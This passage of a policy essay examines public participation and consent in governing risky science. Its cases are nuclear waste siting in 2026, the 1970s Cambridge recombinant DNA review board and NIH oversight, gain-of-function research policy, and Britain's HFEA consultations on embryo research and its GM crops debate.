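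Canada provides the best evidence that an Indigenous refusal can stop a project. Ontario Power Generation had promised the Saugeen Ojibway Nation that it would not build its repository for lower-level radioactive waste without their support. When they voted no in 2020, the company dropped the project, which it had worked on for more than fifteen years. The later site near Ignace is a less clear case, because the developer chose whose consent to seek, which gave it a good deal of influence over the outcome. Eagle Lake First Nation says the site is on its territory too, and it went to court because the developer had not sought its consent as a host. The developer did seek the agreement of Ignace, which is about 40 kilometres from the site.

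Switzerland may show that a country can site a nuclear waste repository without a local veto. In 2022 its waste organisation proposed a site at Nördlich Lägern, near the German border. gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance* reports a 2023 survey in which 73 per cent of nearby residents still expected tensions among the people affected. The main test is still to come, because the federal government and parliament have to approve the site and voters can demand a national referendum.

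The veto probably helped produce consent, mostly by letting unwilling communities withdraw before they organised to fight. It also gave the developer a reason to answer questions it could otherwise have ignored. Reactors and money made it much more likely that some community would stay. Nobody can say how much each factor contributed, because there are only three national programmes to compare, all in rich democracies.

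### The American programme in 2026

The United States has more than 95,000 metric tons of spent fuel and other highly radioactive waste awaiting disposal. In January 2026 the Energy Department invited states to host "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which would combine waste disposal with fuel factories and possibly reactors and data centres. In *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026), the department reports 28 applications from 26 states and promises up to $50 billion in investment and nearly 25,000 jobs from a campus. In July it signed preliminary, non-binding agreements with Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho, according to AP's *5 states offer to accept nuclear waste in exchange for help* (2026).

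State governments are volunteering, a big change from 1987. Utah, which had fought the Goshute storage site, is now a leading candidate. But the department's announcement mentions hosting agreements only with states, and does not provide for a vote by the county or town that would get the waste.

West Virginia joined in September. State officials had offered an old quarry near Harpers Ferry, and residents and local officials found out only afterwards, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *America's Nuclear Waste Impasse*. The governor withdrew the state on 30 September, saying it would not be a dumping ground (Weirton Daily Times, *W.Va. backs out of consideration for Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campus*, 2026). In Sweden, the municipality would have had to agree before the studies began.

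On 1 December the department said it would draft agreements with Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma. Idaho's government says its own talks are continuing, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus* (2026). Tennessee is considering five counties on the Cumberland Plateau, partly because they are near the nuclear laboratory at Oak Ridge. WPLN News' *Tennessee remains in running for U.S. nuclear waste site* (2026) reports that commissioners in Rhea, Clay and Morgan counties voted against the campus this autumn, and that officials in the other two have also objected.

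Federal law still names Yucca Mountain as the only permitted repository. An Energy Department spokesperson said that clause would probably have to change, according to the Pahrump Valley Times' *Nevada senators want to ensure Yucca Mountain nuclear repository 'remains dead'*. Nevada's senators introduced a bill in August to repeal the clause. Their separate bill to require the consent of states, tribes and local officials before anyone builds a repository has stalled in committee.

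## Recombinant DNA: the NIH committee and the Cambridge citizens' board

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA out of one organism, join it to DNA from another, and put the combined molecule, called recombinant DNA, into a bacterium, which copied the molecule each time it divided. They hoped this would let bacteria make medicines such as human insulin. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut. According to Issues in Science and Technology, biologists feared they might give disease-causing bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or put cancer genes into harmless ones. The equipment fitted on an ordinary laboratory bench, so a lot of the work would happen in the middle of cities.

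### From the 1974 pause to the NIH guidelines

Alarm about recombinant DNA began when Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, planned to modify *E. coli* by adding DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Other biologists objected, and Berg postponed the work. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces a first safety conference in 1973 to her plan. Another of Berg's students, John Morrow, then worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to copy animal genes in bacteria, which made the technique look useful and easy.

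In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to postpone the experiments that worried them most. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee. Nobody could enforce the pause, but biologists seem to have respected it.

About 140 people, nearly all of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could go ahead if the safeguards matched the estimated danger, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines, which it released on 23 June 1976.

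The guidelines combined two kinds of containment. Physical containment was meant to keep the bacteria in the laboratory. Its levels ran from P1, which was little more than good laboratory practice, to P4, a sealed facility with airlocks. A P3 laboratory had restricted access and drew air inwards so that bacteria would not drift out. Biological containment was meant to make any bacteria that escaped die. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 was a weakened strain, of which no more than about one in 100 million should survive outside. A millilitre of culture can hold a billion bacteria, so about ten might survive if that much spilled. EK3 required tests in animals to confirm the weakness.

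The NIH could enforce these rules only by withdrawing its money. A private company could ignore them.

### The Cambridge hearings

Harvard University, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, wanted to build a P3 laboratory. Some of its biologists objected, and a local newspaper reported the dispute. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who loathed Harvard, called a public hearing for the day the NIH released its guidelines.

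High-school students opened the hearing by singing "This Land is Your Land", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. Residents picketed with signs reading "No Recombination Without Representation", and Vellucci warned that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein". But he also made a serious argument about input legitimacy, that the public should take a major part in the debate because everyone in the city might be affected.

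The hearing went badly for the scientists. Cambridge Day (2026) reports that people asked them whether there was zero risk, and that their answers about probability were poorly received. Robert Neer, a resident who later helped write the city's rules for companies, recalled that the scientists' voluntary pause had made people more suspicious, because they assumed nobody would accept limits on harmless work. Candour about a danger can evidently reduce trust in the short run, which is one reason the Atomic Energy Commission had avoided it, but it meant the biologists never had to explain why they had hidden a warning.

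At a second hearing, on 7 July, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to *Current Opinion*, an article by the radical scientists' group Science for the People. The council later extended the moratorium by three months and then by another thirty days. It also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to appoint a review board.

### Eight residents and a narrow question

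Sullivan explained his choice of members in a statement for the City of Cambridge (1976). Some people wanted a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. Others wanted a board of scientists. He replied that the city had a problem precisely because scientists disagreed, and that it would be very hard to find knowledgeable scientists without preconceived views. He also mentioned the problems with letting scientists control experiments in which they have an interest. He therefore picked residents from different parts of the city.

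He named nine people, including the city's health commissioner. When it reported, the board had eight members, none of whom did biological research. Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor, chaired it. The others included a structural engineer, a nurse, a nun from a Catholic hospital, an infectious disease doctor, and Sheldon Krimsky, who taught urban policy at Tufts University.

The board considered whether P3 experiments might harm public health in Cambridge. It could hire consultants with Sullivan's approval, ask the universities for reports and laboratory plans, and take questions from residents. It had no power to compel testimony or stop an experiment, and its mandate did not cover whether people ought to alter genes at all or who should profit from it. The board reported its findings to the health commissioner as advice, which the council could ignore.

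On Arnstein's ladder this would be placation, the fifth rung. But the council had already shown that it would stop the research, and it might do so permanently if the board didn't propose acceptable rules. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) therefore had good reason to take a nurse's questions seriously. People at reactor hearings lacked such backing, because the AEC usually wanted to grant the licence.

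Sullivan gave the board two months, according to The Harvard Crimson, but it met twice a week for about four. Scientists from Harvard and MIT explained their experiments in plain language, and the board held public debates between the two sides over the safeguards. Cambridge Day compares the members to a jury and says that supporters of the research had the more polished argument as well as the better data. A weakness of lay review is that people new to a subject may find it hard to tell a good case from a well-presented one.

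The board's conclusions suggest that it did more than pick the better speakers. In December 1976 it unanimously recommended allowing P3 experiments, but only with the weakened EK2 bacteria. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought this excessive and said the rules would be safe enough for P4 experiments. Hayes answered that the NIH might later let researchers do some P4 experiments in P3 laboratories, and that the precaution would hinder them little. The board had borrowed the idea from a University of Michigan study. Hayes, a former mayor, didn't need to know biology to predict that officials would loosen a rule, and he was probably as good at it as anyone.

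Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that Meselson nevertheless praised the board, and so did George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research. Wald said it had "exercised sober judgement", although he still disliked its decision. Because he had lost, his praise is unusually clear evidence of the board's legitimacy, and it fits the Swedish experiments on fair procedures.

### The ordinance and what came after

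When the council voted on 7 February 1977, Vellucci proposed a complete ban and lost. He then joined the other eight councillors in passing the board's recommendations (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied the federal guidelines to all such experiments in the city, whoever paid for them. It also added several requirements:

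- Institutions had to train their laboratory staff, test the altered bacteria for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to check whether any had colonised the workers' guts.
- Each institution's own safety committee had to include a technician and at least one outside resident, whom the city's health board should approve.
- A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review every proposal and visit the laboratories.
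- Nobody could do experiments that needed more containment than P3 with EK2.

Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory. A similar arrangement, in which a local board held the shutdown power instead of city officials, later reassured Slovic's students.

Eight other cities and two states passed their own laws. In 1980 the Cambridge council revived the review board to study commercial manufacturing (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). The rules for companies were stricter than those for universities. The genetic engineering company Biogen opened a laboratory in the city in 1983, and about 130 companies now hold permits there. Sam Lipson, who chairs the city's biosafety committee, says local oversight helped attract them. Lipson is not a neutral source, and companies had an obvious reason to be near Harvard and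 MIT anyway, but the rules clearly did not drive them away.

### The NIH's advisory committee

The NIH had set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in October 1974, as Berg's letter asked. The committee drafted the guidelines, advised on changes to them, and reviewed unusual experiments. The NIH therefore controlled research that it also funded, a conflict much like the AEC's dual mandate.

Yet the NIH kept far more of its authority, partly because the committee met in public, the NIH published proposed changes for comment, and the committee's membership broadened. Nearly all the first members were scientists, but in 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, enlarged the committee to 25 members and required at least a fifth to have expertise in fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Krimsky, from the Cambridge board, was one of the new members.

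New evidence also favoured the NIH. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease concluded that biologists were very unlikely to turn the laboratory strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic germ by accident. NIH scientists then put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, which hardly ever became infected. From 1978 the NIH gradually relaxed the guidelines, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval.

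Biologists could test the feared event directly in mice, so the NIH could give the public a reason for relaxing the rules. A nuclear regulator could not do the same, because it cannot run repeated meltdowns as experiments. The NIH was also lucky that the danger turned out to be small. If the mice had developed tumours, the committee's openness might have looked much less successful.

Open meetings did not prevent all disputes. In 1983 the NIH approved the first outdoor test of genetically modified bacteria, which were meant to protect crops from frost. Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against biotechnology, sued. In 1985 the federal appeals court in Washington found that the NIH had not properly considered the environmental effects, as required by the same law the AEC had violated in the Calvert Cliffs case. The National Library of Medicine's *Engineering the Genes* says that public concern delayed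 the test for several years.

### Gene therapy and the end of case review

As worries about bacteria faded, the committee spent more time on gene therapy, which puts working genes into patients. It discussed each proposed trial in public. In 1997 the NIH took away its power to approve or reject trials but let it continue to discuss new kinds of trial.

In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, who was eighteen, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania, four days after doctors gave him a modified cold virus carrying a corrective gene. He had a liver disorder that he controlled with diet and drugs. The committee had approved the trial in 1995, though some members questioned giving such a risky treatment to fairly healthy volunteers. The FDA later found that the researchers had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers. The head of the institute that ran the trial had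 also founded a company with a financial interest in the work.

The NIH then asked for reports of serious problems in similar trials and received 691. Researchers had previously submitted only 39 of these, although NIH rules required them to report such problems promptly. The committee could question people in public, but it could not ask about side effects that nobody had reported to it.

In 2019 the NIH ended the committee's review of individual gene therapy trials and gave it a broader role advising on new technologies. The NIH argued that the FDA already reviewed every trial and that gene therapy was no longer so unusual. This was a fair reason to end the duplicate review, but because the FDA reviews applications largely in confidence, the public lost a regular chance to hear experts question a trial before it started.

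### Did Asilomar work?

Defenders of Asilomar say it kept the public's confidence while the research went on. Congress considered more than a dozen bills to control recombinant DNA in the late 1970s and passed none. There is no known case of the public health disaster people feared. Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, argues that the pause succeeded because of its two-step containment strategy, but that the same strategy would not work for editing the genes of human embryos.

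Critics reply that the scientists left out most of what mattered. Botelho (2019), in *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era*, notes that scholars who study science have long criticised the meeting as insular. The organisers kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda, and nearly all the participants were biologists, so they mostly discussed laboratory safety.

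The omission of weapons looks worse in hindsight, because the Soviet Union was starting a secret programme that would use genetic engineering to make them. A few days of discussion among biologists could probably have done little about it.

Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, four months after both men had signed the letter calling for a pause. Boyer helped found Genentech in April 1976, before the NIH guidelines came out. This doesn't prove that anyone understated the danger, but Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* had a point when it argued that scientists stood to gain careers and esteem from the research, and so saw its benefits and risks differently from most working people.

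The narrow agenda was defensible. A meeting that tried to settle weapons, patents and the ethics of altering human beings would probably have settled nothing, and the experiments were ready to start. But the agenda stayed narrow afterwards. The NIH guidelines dealt with laboratory safety, and Sullivan asked even the Cambridge board to consider a question about public health. Residents who thought the research was wrong, or that companies should not own its results, had no official place to raise those objections.

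The timing also weakens the claim about public confidence, since Cambridge stopped the more dangerous experiments sixteen months after Asilomar. Issues in Science and Technology argues that the scientists' self-policing was only a small part of a much longer negotiation. Several other towns, including Ann Arbor and Princeton, also worked through the rules for themselves. Some scientists, by contrast, thought the pause had been a mistake. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret his support and campaigned against any legislation, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*.

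The contrast between a secretive Asilomar and a democratic Cambridge can be exaggerated. *A Controversy On Tape*, a study of interviews recorded with participants, argues that the interviews helped create a myth about Cambridge. The city relied on Asilomar's containment system, and its board could start from guidelines that scientists had spent more than a year writing. Asilomar deserves much of the credit for disclosing the danger early and working out the safeguards, but less for persuading the laboratories' neighbours, who had not taken part.

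### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

The old argument resumed in 2011, when two teams announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu able to spread between mammals. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work until January 2013 and that the government issued new rules the next month. Scientists call experiments that give an organism new abilities "gain-of-function" research, though most of it is harmless.

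In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories that may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax, the White House paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017. Under a new framework, a panel in the health department would review the riskiest proposals before the government funded them.

The panel was far more secretive than the NIH's old committee. The department did not publish the names of the panel's members, its discussions or its reasons. In 2019 journalists revealed that the panel had approved two bird flu projects, both connected to the work that had caused the 2011 dispute. Some secrecy was justified because a detailed proposal could help someone make a weapon, but that was no reason to hide the reviewers' names or the general reasons for approval.

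The Covid-19 pandemic made this secrecy much more damaging. The NIH had helped pay for research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, where the outbreak was first detected. Its officials had decided that the work fell outside the framework, so the panel never reviewed it. Nobody has shown that these experiments caused the pandemic. Still, the NIH had to defend a decision about its own funding that no outside body had checked.

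President Biden's administration published a broader policy in May 2024. Critics complained that it did not create an independent agency to review proposals (Zimmer and Anthes, 2025). It also gave the government no direct control over privately funded research (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). The policy never took effect. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to start, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). In the same order, he told agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research.

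### The position in 2026

The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came almost eleven months late, on 28 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that meets two conditions. First, the research must be intended to produce, actually produce, or carry a substantial risk of producing one of seven results, such as making a germ spread more easily or resist treatment. Second, it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". Research that might meet the definition must go to a single review body for the whole government.

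The funding agencies set up this body, though the policy describes it as "independent third-party." Officials will sit on it alongside experts, and it only makes recommendations to the agency that wants to fund the work. It is more open than the 2017 panel because it must report publicly each year on its recommendations. It must also provide its members' names, though the policy does not specify to whom. It may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declare that the rules do not apply to them, and an institution can lose its federal life science funding for up to five years over a false declaration.

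Local people have a smaller role in this system than they had in Cambridge. Each institution must have its own review group of at least five experts, but the policy only encourages institutions to include residents. The ban does not cover privately funded work at institutions that receive no federal money, and according to the policy, stopping that work would take a new law.

Scientists disagree about whether the policy is too strict. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long campaigned against such experiments, welcomed it in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who also wants tighter controls, thought it could be anything from "too permissive to too restrictive" in practice, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The wording leaves the agencies a lot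 of discretion, so their decisions will matter more than the definition.

The agencies had until October to set up the review body and until November to publish detailed guidance. Work that the NIH flagged in 2025 as potentially dangerous stays suspended until they finish both, as Cobb explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026).

The NIH also wants to replace the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a policy covering natural germs and toxins as well as modified organisms, and the agency took comments until 19 October. People now have to file a freedom of information request to see the incident reports that laboratories send to the NIH. Under the draft, institutions would have to post all their incident reports, including minor ones, on a public website, according to an NIH comparison (2026). The draft would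 also let one member of a local safety committee approve some lower-risk experiments on behalf of the whole committee, which the current guidelines forbid.

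## Britain's embryo research authority and its debate on GM crops

The American rules on recombinant DNA dealt only with safety, but Britain also had to face a moral question when scientists wanted to experiment on human embryos. In July 1978 an English woman gave birth to the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg in a laboratory and then place the embryo in the womb. IVF left spare embryos that scientists wanted to study and would then destroy. Many people thought that destroying an embryo was killing a human being, and safety tests could not settle that objection.

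In July 1982 the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend a policy. Seven of its sixteen members were doctors or scientists, and the others included lawyers, social workers and a theologian. Their work led to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which has licensed embryo research since 1991. Verity Harding has cited the HFEA as a precedent for governing AI.

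### How the Warnock committee reached a settlement

The Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) explained that "when does a person begin?" looks like a question of fact, but that any answer mixes facts with moral judgements. The committee therefore asked how people ought to treat an embryo. Its members never agreed on what an embryo is, but they could all accept that it deserved a "special status" and some protection in law.

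The committee also looked for something the public agreed on, and found that people with very different opinions about embryos generally wanted some limit that scientists could not cross. It saw the law as the minimum that a society with many moral views could live with. Individuals were free to follow stricter rules, so a couple who objected to IVF could choose not to use it. This approach was not entirely neutral, because being allowed to avoid harming embryos oneself is no compromise for someone who thinks embryos have the same right to life as children.

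Three members of the Warnock committee opposed all research on embryos. Four others would have allowed research on spare embryos but thought it wrong to create embryos for research. Only nine of the sixteen members therefore supported the recommendation to allow both. The committee printed the dissents in full, and Warnock wrote that they reflected the range of views in society.

The committee was less open about its evidence. About 300 expert individuals and organisations contributed, and the public sent 695 letters and submissions. According to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, the committee never published this material or explained how it had influenced the recommendations.

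### The fourteen-day limit

The committee recommended that nobody should keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for more than fourteen days after fertilisation. It admitted that development is continuous and that no stage is biologically more important than another, but it thought the public needed a precise limit.

It chose fourteen days because of the primitive streak, a line of cells that appears on about the fifteenth day and is the first recognisable feature of the embryo proper. Until the streak appears, one embryo can still become identical twins, so it is hard to claim that it is already a particular individual.

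The British Medical Association also wanted a fourteen-day limit, while the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists proposed seventeen days, when the nervous system begins to form. People who cared only about whether the embryo could feel pain might have allowed about three weeks. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* notes that an American advisory board had proposed fourteen days in 1979.

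For its first quarter of a century, the 14-day limit barely restricted scientists, because nobody could grow embryos for that long. *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* points out that when the limit was set, scientists still found it difficult to keep embryos alive in the laboratory at all. Two teams first reported growing embryos up to the limit in 2016, according to *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies*.

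### The 1990 Act

Parliament took six years to act on the committee's report, and it nearly banned the research first. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 in favour of Enoch Powell's bill to ban it, but the bill ran out of time. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists then set up a voluntary licensing body, while scientists and patients campaigned to change MPs' minds. In April 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow the research, days after doctors in London reported the first pregnancies from embryos that they had tested to avoid inherited disease.

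The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 followed the Warnock committee's plan closely. Scientists need a separate licence for each research project. To get one, they must show that the project is necessary or desirable for a purpose listed in the law and that it cannot be done without human embryos. Fertility clinics also need licences, and the HFEA inspects both clinics and research laboratories. Anyone who keeps an embryo for longer than fourteen days can go to prison for up to ten years.

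The authority's chair must be a lay member, and doctors and researchers must hold fewer than half of the other seats. The Warnock committee had wanted a lay chair to show the public that the professions did not control it.

Parliament sets the outer limits on embryo research, and the HFEA decides individual cases within them. The HFEA cannot license research on embryos past fourteen days, however good the reasons. The US Atomic Energy Commission, by contrast, largely set its own standard for how much danger a reactor could pose, so people who disagreed with the standard had to attack the agency.

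### The consultation on hybrid embryos

In November 2006 teams at King's College London and Newcastle University applied to put human DNA into eggs from animals such as cows, because human eggs were scarce. They hoped to extract stem cells for studying disease from the resulting embryos, called "cytoplasmic hybrids", which would be less than 0.1 per cent animal. The 1990 Act did not clearly cover such embryos. The HFEA had been asking for clearer legislation since 2002, according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Fifth Report*.

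In December the government proposed a ban, which caused an outcry among MPs and scientists (Dyer, 2007, *HFEA is to launch public debate on hybrid animal-human embryos*). The HFEA decided that it had the power to license the research but would consult the public first. An MP asked its chair, Shirley Harrison, whether she would look at the arguments rather than the numbers even if two million people objected and fifty were in favour. She replied, "Absolutely" (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Minutes of Evidence*).

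The consultation cost £140,000 and used four methods. The table combines participant numbers from Participedia's *Public Consultation on Human-Animal Embryos for Research* with results from *What Does the British Public Think About Human-Animal Hybrid Embryos?*.

| Method | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops | 104 people in six cities, 44 of whom met again for a full day | Initial aversion, but most came to accept the research if it could help in studying serious diseases |
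| Opinion poll | 2,073 people | 35% for and 48% against hybrids "purely for research"; 61% for and 25% against when the question named Parkinson's and motor neurone disease |
| Written replies | 736 individuals and 74 organisations | On one question, individuals were 71% against and 12% for; organisations were 42% against and 31% for |
| Public meeting | 153 people | 63% thought the benefits did not outweigh the ethical concerns, and 34% thought they did |

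The poll's two results show how much the wording affected people's answers. Neither question was neutral, because the first left out the reason for the research and the second left out scientists' doubts that it would work. In a different poll the following May, up to 70 per cent of people opposed hybrids when the question mentioned alternatives.

In September 2007 the HFEA announced that it saw "no fundamental reason to prevent" hybrid embryo research, though each team would have to show that its project was necessary and desirable. It acknowledged that people were generally opposed unless the work was tightly regulated and likely to lead to scientific or medical advances (HFEA 2007). The agency issued two licences in January 2008. That May the Commons voted 336 to 176 to permit hybrid embryos, so elected politicians soon took responsibility for the decision.

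The promised benefits of hybrid embryos never arrived. In *HFEA Chief Executive, Peter Thompson, on the special status of the embryo*, Thompson conceded in 2024 that the science had not justified the time Parliament spent on hybrids. This did no obvious damage to the HFEA's authority, perhaps because few people were still following the issue.

### The consultation on mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria supply a cell with energy and contain a few genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause severe or fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the parents' main DNA into a donor's egg or embryo that has healthy mitochondria. The child gets about 0.1 per cent of its DNA from the donor, and a girl can pass that DNA on to her own children.

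The law allowed Parliament to permit this through regulations, and in 2012 the government asked the HFEA to find out what the public thought. About ninety people attended workshops in three cities, and a similar number came to two public meetings. The HFEA also surveyed nearly 1,000 people, ran a small focus group with patients and received 1,836 replies to an open questionnaire. Participants in the workshops and the survey leaned in favour, but most people who answered the questionnaire were opposed.

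In March 2013 the HFEA advised ministers that the treatment had general support, provided it was safe enough and properly regulated. Its panel of scientists reviewed the safety evidence several times. When ministers then consulted on draft regulations, most replies again opposed the treatment. The government also adopted a working definition of "genetic modification" that excluded the treatment, which critics saw as a way to avoid an alarming phrase.

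In February 2015 the Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128, and the Lords by 280 to 48. The HFEA granted the first clinic licence in 2017, and in July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the births of eight babies.

### Did the HFEA consult to justify itself?

In both consultations, the HFEA gave cautious approval although most of the people who wrote in were opposed. Baylis (2009), in *The HFEA public consultation process on hybrids and chimeras*, concluded that the process was flawed and that the authority's summaries misrepresented what the public had told it. A critic writing for the Progress Educational Trust, a charity concerned with infertility and genetic conditions, accused the HFEA of skewing consultations towards its own agenda and excluding from its board people who wanted more protection for embryos. He noted that by 2008 the authority had refused only one research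 licence, which it granted on appeal.

The government said that the HFEA works with scientists to improve their applications before deciding on them. That could explain the lack of refusals, but so could the regulator being too close to the scientists.

The HFEA's best defence is that written replies are a poor measure of public opinion, because people with strong views are more likely to send them and campaigns can prompt thousands more. The workshops recruited a mixture of people and gave them time to learn. Harrison had said openly as early as the hybrids consultation that she would not go by the number of replies on each side.

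But the HFEA and its contractor also helped to write the workshop handouts, and the participants could not decide anything. Participedia credits the participants with the condition that hybrid research be "both necessary and desirable", but this added little because the law already required research to be necessary *or* desirable. On Arnstein's ladder, both exercises were consultation. Strong opposition in the workshops might have stopped the HFEA, but hostile letters almost certainly could not have. To win, opponents had to persuade Parliament, where they at least had a fair chance to defeat the measure.

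### "GM Nation?"

Britain's debate on genetically modified (GM) crops gave the public much more influence over the agenda, but no more over the result. Scientists make these crops by adding genes, such as ones that help the plant survive weedkiller. Unlabelled GM soya began arriving in British food in 1996, a few months after ministers admitted that beef from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease", could probably kill people. By the end of the decade, supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products.

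An official advisory commission recommended a national debate on GM crops, and the government gave an independent board £500,000 to run one, twice its first offer. The board began with nine workshops where members of the public identified the questions that mattered to them. In June and July 2003 there were about 675 meetings, most organised by local groups or councils, and people returned nearly 37,000 questionnaires.

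In the questionnaires, 86 per cent of respondents were unhappy with the idea of eating GM food, and 54 per cent never wanted farmers to grow GM crops in Britain. The board reported widespread mistrust of the government and the biotechnology companies.

Because anyone could take part in the debate, critics suspected that campaigners had dominated it. The board had also recruited 77 ordinary people to meet twice in focus groups and look into GM crops in between. They became more aware of possible benefits, but their concerns about the risks also hardened. This fits poorly with the deficit model, which predicts that learning more reassures people.

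Researchers at the University of East Anglia evaluated the debate and surveyed a representative sample, of whom 36 per cent opposed GM food, 13 per cent supported it, and 39 per cent were neither for nor against. The debate had therefore exaggerated how strongly people felt, but had correctly shown that opponents outnumbered supporters.

In the hybrid workshops, by contrast, learning more made people less hostile. The research promised to help patients, whereas the GM crops mainly offered benefits to farmers and seed companies. The HFEA's participants were also given handouts and heard invited speakers, while the GM groups found much of their information for themselves. Either difference might explain the result.

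The debate settled little, largely because nobody had specified what it was supposed to decide. The government commissioned separate reviews of the science and the economics, and published the main results of its farm trials only after the debate had ended. European Union law also controlled which GM seeds could go on sale, so ministers could not impose a permanent ban just because the public wanted one.

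In March 2004 the government chose to judge GM crops case by case. It ruled out beet and oilseed rape because the trials suggested that growing them would harm wildlife, but approved one type of maize with conditions. Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it within weeks because the conditions made it uneconomic. Farmers never grew the crop commercially, but this was more because of the conditions and weak demand than because of the 37,000 questionnaires.

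### The plan to abolish the HFEA

In July 2010 a new coalition government that wanted fewer public bodies proposed to abolish the HFEA. Most of its work would go to the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and care homes in England.

Scientists were divided over the HFEA. At a Progress Educational Trust debate in January 2011, the biologist Robin Lovell-Badge called Britain's system better than the alternatives, while the fertility doctor Alison Murdoch hoped that abolition would give clinics and researchers more freedom. HFEA supporters often credited regulation for Britain's strength in stem cell research, but the fertility specialist Robert Winston had argued in 2007 that the United States, with little regulation, produced the best work in the field.

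Ministers dropped the plan in January 2013, after most respondents to a consultation opposed it for fear of losing the HFEA's expertise and the public's confidence. The Care Quality Commission was also recovering from failures. The respondents included the British Medical Association and the Wellcome Trust, so the HFEA survived partly because many of the people it regulated preferred it to the replacement. Their support is good evidence of the HFEA's reputation in medicine but weaker evidence of public opinion.

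The Department of Health and Social Care's later *Independent review of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA)* (2023) reached a similar conclusion, finding that a merger would save little and might reduce public confidence.

### An ageing law

The same review found that the HFEA has weak control over the modern fertility business. Many private clinics sell "add-ons", extra treatments that often have little evidence behind them. The HFEA gives the least promising a red rating, but it cannot stop clinics from offering them to patients who have been told about the risks. *The Legacy of the Warnock Report* (2021) observes that the Warnock committee did not foresee a lucrative market in fertility treatment. The HFEA had more success reducing the number of twins and triplets from IVF by working with doctors to discourage transferring several embryos at once.

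In November 2023 the HFEA asked for new laws that would give it a wider choice of penalties for clinics and make it easier to adapt the rules to new science. In its consultation on the changes, 97 per cent of 4,563 members of the public opposed letting ministers make some future changes through secondary legislation, which gets less scrutiny in Parliament. Right To Life UK, which published that figure, had given its supporters an online tool for responding to the consultation.

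A year later the HFEA's board recommended extending the limit on embryo research to 28 days and requiring scientists to justify each extra day. The board thought research in those extra days could help explain miscarriages and congenital disease.

Right To Life UK's *HFEA propose removal of 14 day limit for experimenting on human embryos* had already objected that a regulator should apply the law rather than lobby to change it. Thompson replied in effect that the HFEA has a duty to advise and that Parliament decides. The Warnock committee did want the authority to advise ministers. But advocating a looser limit is risky for an agency that people trust partly because it enforces the existing one.

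Parliament debated the ageing Act on 4 June 2026. In its briefing, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, urged the government to update the law for two technologies it fits badly. One is embryo models, which scientists grow from stem cells without fertilising an egg. The other is eggs and sperm made from stem cells, which might let infertile people have genetically related children. The council is also reviewing the fourteen-day limit, with work that includes a Citizens' Summit of more than 100 people who broadly represent the population. It planned to publish its conclusions in autumn 2026.

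### What carried the HFEA's authority?

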